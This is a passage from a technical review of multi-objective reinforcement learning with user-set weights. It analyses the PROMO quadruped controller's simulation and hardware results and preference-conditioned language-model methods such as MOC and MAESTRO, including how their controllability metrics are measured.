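There is less evidence that a weak penalty helps. Controllability rises to 0.88, falls to 0.78 and rises again to 0.86 as λ increases, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty. Mousa and colleagues don't report how much these values vary between seeds. What appears to be the same configuration as λ = 10⁻⁵ scored 0.79 here but 0.74 in a separate experiment, so differences of 0.05 probably mean little. The gain of 0.08 at λ = 10⁻⁶ could be real, but three seeds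 are too few to be confident.

The diversity penalty was set to 10⁻⁵ for the final controller, which was chosen for its higher hypervolume, fewer falls and slightly higher reward. Controllability at that setting was no better than without the penalty, so this experiment gives little evidence that the penalty makes PROMO respond to its weights.

These figures are averages over objectives, so a reversed response on an individual objective could go unnoticed. The correlation for each objective at λ = 10⁻⁴ would show whether the penalty had increased a response in the wrong direction.

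### Other ways of combining the objectives

Ambadkar and colleagues also tried replacing D3PO's weighted sum with non-linear rules, in the hope of reaching dents in the Pareto front. One of these was

(1/τ) log Σᵢ exp(τwᵢLᵢ),

where τ sets how strongly the largest term dominates. With a small τ the rule behaved much like the weighted sum, and with a large one training became unstable. They blame a mismatch with PPO's clipping limit, which assumes that the importance of each objective stays fixed during an update. Another rule gave more weight to objectives whose predicted returns were close to their worst values, but small errors in the predictions then caused large swings in the weights.

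These failures don't rule out non-linear rules in general. Ambadkar and colleagues intended the logarithmic rule to favour whichever objective was doing worst, but the formula as printed favours the largest term. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Jiang and colleagues used with PPO, does favour the objective with the largest weighted shortfall.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues change how the gradients combine. Their framework trains one weight-conditioned policy and works with existing multi-objective optimisation algorithms or with their own "preference-regularized" algorithm. Ambadkar and colleagues, who compared the method with their own, explain that it computes a policy gradient for each objective and then adjusts the resulting update to reduce conflict. Each update requires solving a small optimisation problem, a constrained quadratic program.

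An invented case shows what such a modification can do. Suppose the courier's policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for speed and (−0.8, 0.6) for battery. At weights of (0.9, 0.1), the weighted gradient is (0.82, 0.06), and a small step in that direction raises speed but lowers battery. A small step along (0.2, 0.6) would raise both equally.

For steps of equal length, the weighted gradient raises this user's scalarised return about 2.6 times as fast as the compromise direction, which avoids the conflict. The compromise direction is also the same at every setting of the weights, so a program that always took it would train the same behaviour for a user who wanted speed and one who wanted to save battery. An optimiser that avoids conflict therefore needs another way to account for the weights, which is presumably the purpose of the preference regularisation.

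The form of the regularisation affects what kind of response the policy learns. Ambadkar and colleagues list cosine similarity as the method's counterpart to their own diversity penalty. If that means the similarity between weights and returns, as in PD-MORL, the term favours a response in a particular direction, which a diversity penalty cannot do. That direction would be right only for users who want returns in proportion to their weights.

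Yang, Zhou and colleagues support the method with a theoretical analysis of its convergence and controllability. They report better controllability, more diverse solutions and higher utility than earlier methods. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, they measured controllability with cosine similarity. This measure doesn't show how far each return moves when a user changes its weight.

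In Ambadkar and colleagues' tests, the method had a lower hypervolume than D3PO on all five robot tasks, though it came second on two of them. On the building task, it hadn't finished training after five days. The two methods also use different learning algorithms, so the comparison can't show whether clipping first is better than adjusting the gradients. The tests didn't measure controllability, so they leave the main claim of Yang, Zhou and colleagues untested.

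## Changing the weights in deployed systems: a walking robot and language models

Some weight-conditioned systems have moved beyond games and simulated benchmarks. Mousa and colleagues ran PROMO, their controller for four-legged robots, on a real robot with several weight settings, and other researchers have trained language models that take the weights as part of the prompt. These are still laboratory systems, but their weights correspond to things a user might want, such as steadier walking or safer answers.

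### Three weights and a fixed term

PROMO's reward has 11 terms, but its user sets only three weights, for tracking, stability and efficiency. The tracking objective rewards the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. Stability penalises bouncing, rolling, pitching and leaning. Efficiency penalises high motor torque, fast joint acceleration and abrupt changes of action. The remaining three terms help the robot to walk at all. One rewards steps that keep a foot off the ground for more than half a second, and the other two penalise uneven use of the feet and joint positions far from a normal stance.

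With r for the vector of the three weighted objectives and p for the sum of the fixed terms, the reward at each step is

w·r + p.

Mousa and colleagues don't let the user set p, because a user may have a view on energy use but is unlikely to have one on how long a foot should stay in the air. Each extra weight would also add a dimension to the space that training has to cover.

With the fixed term included, the law of supply still holds, because p cancels when the two optimality inequalities are added, but the guarantee about raising a single weight no longer does. Suppose one behaviour returns 1 on speed, 2 on battery and 0 on the fixed term, and another returns 0, 0 and 1.5. At weights of (0.1, 0.9), the first behaviour has the higher total, 1.9 to 1.5. At (0.9, 0.1), its total is only 1.1, so the second behaviour is optimal and the speed return falls from 1 to 0 even though its weight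 has risen. This happens because moving weight from an objective with large returns to one with small returns shrinks the weighted part of the total, so the fixed term counts for more. A fall in a return during a sweep is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in PROMO than in a policy trained on w·r alone.

### Removing the fixed terms, or giving them a weight

Mousa and colleagues compared four ways of handling the fixed terms. Controllability is again the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return, averaged over objectives.

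| Treatment of the walking terms | Training reward | Controllability | Runs with a fall | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, outside the weights | 27.06 | 0.741 | 6.0% | 0.693 |
| Removed | 25.63 | 0.638 | 13.1% | 0.906 |
| Merged into the three objectives | 26.72 | 0.699 | 16.5% | 0.626 |
| Fourth objective with its own weight | 26.86 | 0.447 | 21.8% | 0.512 |

Without the walking terms, hypervolume rises by almost a third, but controllability drops and the robot falls over more than twice as often. We should expect hypervolume to rise, because it counts only tracking, stability and efficiency, and the policy can now optimize those three alone. Mousa and colleagues report that when most of the weight was on efficiency, this version did not walk properly, which can save a lot of energy.

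Giving the walking terms their own weight produced the worst controllability and the most falls, although the training reward was less than 1 per cent lower than with fixed terms. When those terms have little weight, the policy gains little reward from keeping a workable gait. The controllability figure may overstate the loss of control, because with a fourth weight the ratios of the others can change in more ways, which can lower rank correlations even for an optimal policy, but this does not explain the falls.

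Merging the terms into the objectives lowers controllability by only 0.04, which is within the variation already seen between PROMO experiments. The main reason to keep the terms separate is that falls nearly tripled when they were merged.

### The response in simulation

In the most detailed test, Mousa and colleagues drew 100 weight vectors uniformly from the simplex and, for each one, ran 1,024 simulated robots for 20 seconds with disturbances. The rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return was 0.775 for tracking, 0.829 for stability and 0.927 for efficiency. The robots fell in 7.5 per cent of runs.

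These correlations are strong, and the lowest does not necessarily indicate a defect. Tracking and efficiency conflict most clearly. If they traded off along a smooth front and stability played no part, an optimal policy's behaviour would depend only on the ratio of their weights. With weights drawn uniformly, each of the two would then have a rank correlation of 5/6, or 0.83. The real problem is more complicated, but 0.775 is not far below that figure.

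Separate tests at a few settings help show how large the response is, which correlations don't. Raising the tracking weight from a third to 0.8 increases the tracking return from 18.7 to 20.1, or 7 per cent. The same change in the stability weight cuts the stability penalty by 21 per cent, and in the efficiency weight it cuts the efficiency penalty by 59 per cent. A user can therefore reduce the robot's effort a good deal by changing the weights, but can improve its tracking only a little, perhaps because it already tracks well at equal weights.

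About half of the 100 test vectors contain at least one weight lower than any used in training. PROMO never trains with a weight below 0.1, because a robot with no weight on tracking would lose the signal that teaches it to walk, and this restricts training to 49 per cent of the simplex (0.7²). The correlations are high despite this restriction. Most failures occurred near the edges of the simplex, but we can't tell whether unfamiliar weights caused them or whether extreme weights are harder to satisfy. Separate fall rates for test vectors inside and outside the training range would help to settle this.

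#### Four settings against MOPPO

Mousa and colleagues also compared PROMO with MOPPO at equal weights and at three settings that put 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. PROMO's controllability was 0.662 and MOPPO's was 0.492.

Four settings can show very little about whether returns follow the order of the weights. Each objective has the weights 0.8, 0.33, 0.1 and 0.1, so two tie. If the returns don't tie, the highest possible coefficient is 0.95, and returns in random order reach it one time in 12. If the return at equal weights (0.33) drops just below the better of the two returns at 0.1, that objective's coefficient falls from 0.95 to 0.63, which lowers the average over three objectives by 0.11. Two such swaps in a single policy would lower its average by more than the gap between PROMO and MOPPO. PROMO's score rises from 0.662 with four settings to 0.843 with 100.

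The other results of this comparison are more convincing. PROMO averages a scalarised return of 3.96 and falls in 8.4 per cent of runs, while MOPPO averages 2.21 and falls in 19.4 per cent. PROMO also has a more elaborate network and a diversity penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the design is responsible for the better results.

PROMO also beat specialist controllers, which Mousa and colleagues trained separately, each for one setting of the weights. The specialists' scalarised return averaged 3.26. They are weak references, because a specialist that was optimal for its own weights would not have scored below PROMO, at least if the fixed terms lowered both controllers' rewards by about the same amount. Mousa and colleagues suggest that training with many different weights may itself make the shared policy better at walking, but they have not tested this.

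### Tests on the real robot

In the hardware tests, Mousa and colleagues ran the policy on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, without further training. They tested the same four settings under three kinds of command: a recorded sequence, fast joystick driving and slow joystick driving. They ran five trials of each combination, and the table gives the averages.

| Commands | Main weight on | Velocity error (m/s) | Position error (m) | Energy (J/m) | Peak tilt (rad) |
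|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | equal weights | 0.444 | 0.534 | 124.6 | 0.196 |
| | efficiency | 0.444 | 0.624 | 102.3 | 0.187 |
| | stability | 0.428 | 0.538 | 132.4 | 0.158 |
| | tracking | 0.493 | 0.405 | 169.6 | 0.281 |
| Fast | equal weights | 0.437 | 1.594 | 180.5 | 0.266 |
| | efficiency | 0.737 | 1.641 | 125.7 | 0.168 |
| | stability | 0.841 | 0.919 | 208.7 | 0.109 |
| | tracking | 0.753 | 1.187 | 289.3 | 0.213 |
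| Slow | equal weights | 0.332 | 0.876 | 129.6 | 0.127 |
| | efficiency | 0.770 | 1.239 | 114.9 | 0.175 |
| | stability | 2.203 | 0.931 | 135.8 | 0.116 |
| | tracking | 0.438 | 0.537 | 146.5 | 0.146 |

If we judge efficiency by energy, tracking by position error and stability by peak tilt, the favoured objective does better than under equal weights in all nine cases. In eight of them, it also has its best value across the four settings, while chance would produce about two such cases. This is good evidence that favouring an objective still improves it on a real machine.

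The largest improvements were 30.4 per cent less energy, 38.7 per cent less position error and 59.0 per cent less tilt, all in joystick runs, where the driver's commands varied from run to run. The runs with recorded commands give better estimates of the weights' effect, because the commands were identical for every setting. In those runs, energy fell by 17.9 per cent, position error by 24.2 per cent and tilt by 19.4 per cent.

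Tracking looks worse when measured by velocity. PROMO's tracking objective rewards the robot for matching a commanded velocity, not for its position. Yet velocity error was higher under the tracking setting than at equal weights in all three regimes, by 11, 72 and 32 per cent. Mousa and colleagues suggest that the robot reacts more aggressively to new commands and so drifts less over a long run. The shape of the reward may also contribute. It levels off for large errors, so missing the target speed by 2 m/s lowers the reward hardly more than missing it by 1 m/s. The velocity error in the table is a root mean square, which a few large misses can dominate, so a policy can earn more tracking reward and still have a larger velocity error.

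Raising one weight often made the robot perform worse on other measures. Under the tracking setting, it used 60 per cent more energy per metre in fast driving, and its peak tilt was 43 per cent higher with recorded commands. In fast driving, the stability setting followed the route more closely than the tracking setting did.

The most unusual value is the velocity error of 2.203 m/s under the stability setting in slow driving, more than six times the error at equal weights. Mousa and colleagues take it as a sign that a robot near standstill can keep its body steady while controlling its speed badly. But PROMO was trained on commands of at most 1 m/s in each direction, and its energy use and tilt were ordinary in these trials. One bad trial or a motion-tracking fault could also have produced this average, and the results of the five individual trials would probably show which.

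Mousa and colleagues tested four settings with five trials each, and they don't claim statistical significance or a dense test of controllability. They also kept the weights constant within every run, so the hardware results don't show how the robot responds if an operator changes the weights while it is walking. The experimenters did make such mid-run changes with the Tetris agent. PROMO's memory covers only ten control steps, or a fifth of a second, so any delay it causes should be short.

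### Language models that read their weights

A language model can be treated as a policy whose actions are pieces of text. Its reward comes from a reward model, a second network that scores finished responses and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. With separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, each response gets a vector of three scores. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) uses the same construction as for the courier, writing a weight-conditioned language model as π(y | x, w), the probability of response y to prompt x under weights w.

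The main reason to train a single language model that reads the weights is to save computing time. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed 102 hours on one graphics processor to train a separate model for each of 11 weight settings, but only 9 hours to train a single model that takes the weights as input. Other methods don't give the model the weights. Rewarded soups trains a model for each objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) train a few policies to cover the Pareto front and let the user pick one, since people may find it hard to express what they want as weights.

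#### How MOC works

He and colleagues call their method Multi-Objective Control, or MOC. They use it to fine-tune models with about 7 billion parameters, as follows:

1. The program picks a weight vector from a fixed list, which for two objectives runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and writes it in front of the prompt, with a marker for each objective.
2. The model writes a response, and the reward models score it. The program rescales each score by subtracting the running average, dividing by two standard deviations and adding 1.
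3. Training then has two aims. One is the usual weighted sum of the PPO objectives. The other is to bring the average reward vector close to the weight vector, with a penalty once the mean squared error exceeds 0.1.
4. For each update, the program mixes the two aims in the proportion that makes their combined push as small as possible. With exact gradients, this direction improves both aims unless no direction can. Exact gradients would be too expensive for a model of this size, so He and colleagues use a cheaper bound based on the advantages.

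The rescaling in the second step turns an average score into 1, so a weight of 1 corresponds to an average reward, 0.5 to one standard deviation below average, and 0 to two standard deviations below. If a user puts all the weight on helpfulness, the second aim therefore pushes harmlessness down while it is near its average. Under plain linear weights, an objective with no weight would not count. He and colleagues say that a higher reward is not always a better outcome when the purpose is control. The rule should spread the outcomes out, but a user who gives harmlessness no weight may not have meant to ask for less of it.

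#### What He and colleagues measured

With two objectives, MOC puts all 11 settings in perfect order, with a Kendall's coefficient of 1.00, for both humour against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. Separate models trained at five settings also score 1.00 on both pairs, and rewarded soups score 1.00 and 0.96, so this is not the clear win that He and colleagues present. Only rewards-in-context, which puts target rewards rather than weights in the prompt, is clearly behind, with 0.78 and 0.91.

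The coefficient ranks outcomes by their angle from a fixed reference point, not by each reward separately, so the order could be perfect even if humour rose with its weight while helpfulness stayed the same. The average distance between two of a model's outcomes shows the size of the response more clearly. MOC's outcomes are in perfect order and are also farther apart than those of rewarded soups, with an average distance of 1.4 to 1.6 on the reward scale compared with about 1.0.

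The order also held for weights between the trained ones. A version based on another model, Qwen2.5, scored 0.96, meaning one pair out of 55 was in the wrong order.

For three objectives, He and colleagues compared each reward with its own weight at 11 settings.

| Objective | MOC | Rewards-in-context |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.828 | 0.229 |
| Helpfulness | 0.506 | 0.343 |
| Humour | 0.648 | 0.428 |

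Some settings share the same weight on an objective, so even a perfect ordering would score about 0.95 here. On helpfulness, roughly a quarter of the pairs with different weights are in the wrong order. With purely linear weights, some of this misordering could be expected, because the ratio of the other weights also changes. It is harder to justify for MOC, which also aims for each reward to match its own weight regardless of the others.

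The comparison is somewhat unfair to rewards-in-context. The version that Mukherjee and colleagues describe sets an objective's target to the maximum once its weight reaches 1/J, where J is the number of objectives. Six of the 11 test settings give harmlessness a weight of at least a third, so all six would have the same target. Even a model that hit every target, apart from small random errors, would average only about 0.69. This explains some of the gap to MOC, but hardly explains a score of 0.229.

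#### Which weights to train on

Lee and colleagues state the weights in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists some. At equal weights, it adds advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses.

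They mainly ask how often each weight vector should appear in training. They compared fixed distributions concentrated in the middle of the range with others concentrated at the ends. In the most central one, a given objective gets more than 0.9 of the weight in fewer than 1 draw in 1,000, and in the most extreme one in about 1 draw in 5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the most central distribution worked best of the three they tried. For humour and helpfulness, it worked worst, and the outcomes covered only a small part of the front. This is direct evidence that too little training on extreme weights can limit what a policy achieves at those weights, depending on the objectives.

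The method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the weight distribution during training. Before each update, it draws a few weight vectors, scores the responses, and shifts the distribution towards the weights with the lowest scalarised scores. PPO then trains on weights from the new distribution. On both pairs, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions.

However, a low score doesn't always mean that a setting needs more training. An optimal courier earns 10 with all the weight on one objective but only 6 at equal weights. The program would keep returning to equal weights, even though the courier can't improve there. The gap between the current score and the best attainable one would be a better guide, but estimating it takes a lot of computation.

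#### Fronts, averages and reward models

Lee and colleagues plot Pareto fronts and report four scores: hypervolume, the average scalarised return that users receive, the return at the worst-served weights, and the gap between the best- and worst-served weights. On both assistant tasks, MAESTRO has the highest average return (1.32 against 1.12 for the best rival, and 1.51 against 1.23), and its worst-served users also do better. On summarising, it comes third in average return.

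None of the four scores measures only the response to the weights. The average return also depends on skill, and Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap may mean the model does not respond to its weights. For example, the courier that always returns (9, 9) has a gap of 0, while an optimal courier has a gap of 4.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes separate directions for helpfulness and verbosity, and also presents its results as Pareto fronts. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) call for a proper benchmark and warn that performance does not change linearly with reward weights. None of their eight proposed measures, which include weighted performance and hypervolume, checks whether each outcome follows its own weight. Of these language-model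 studies, only the one by He and colleagues reports how each outcome changes with its weight.

Even a perfect correlation would describe only the scores of reward models, which may not capture what the user means. The humour model in Lee and colleagues' experiments gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations, so a user who asks for more humour may mostly get shorter answers. To check for such problems, they rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores of rewards-in-context dropped sharply, which suggests that it had learned to score well only on particular reward models.

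Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model could follow weights on a pair of objectives it had not been trained on. They trained it on one pair, then changed only the prompt to name another. Its outcomes covered four to five times the range of the base model's under the same prompts. The base model was Llama 2, from 2023, whose outputs barely changed with the percentages. A current model might follow such instructions much better without being trained to, and testing that would need only a sweep of prompts and a set of reward models.
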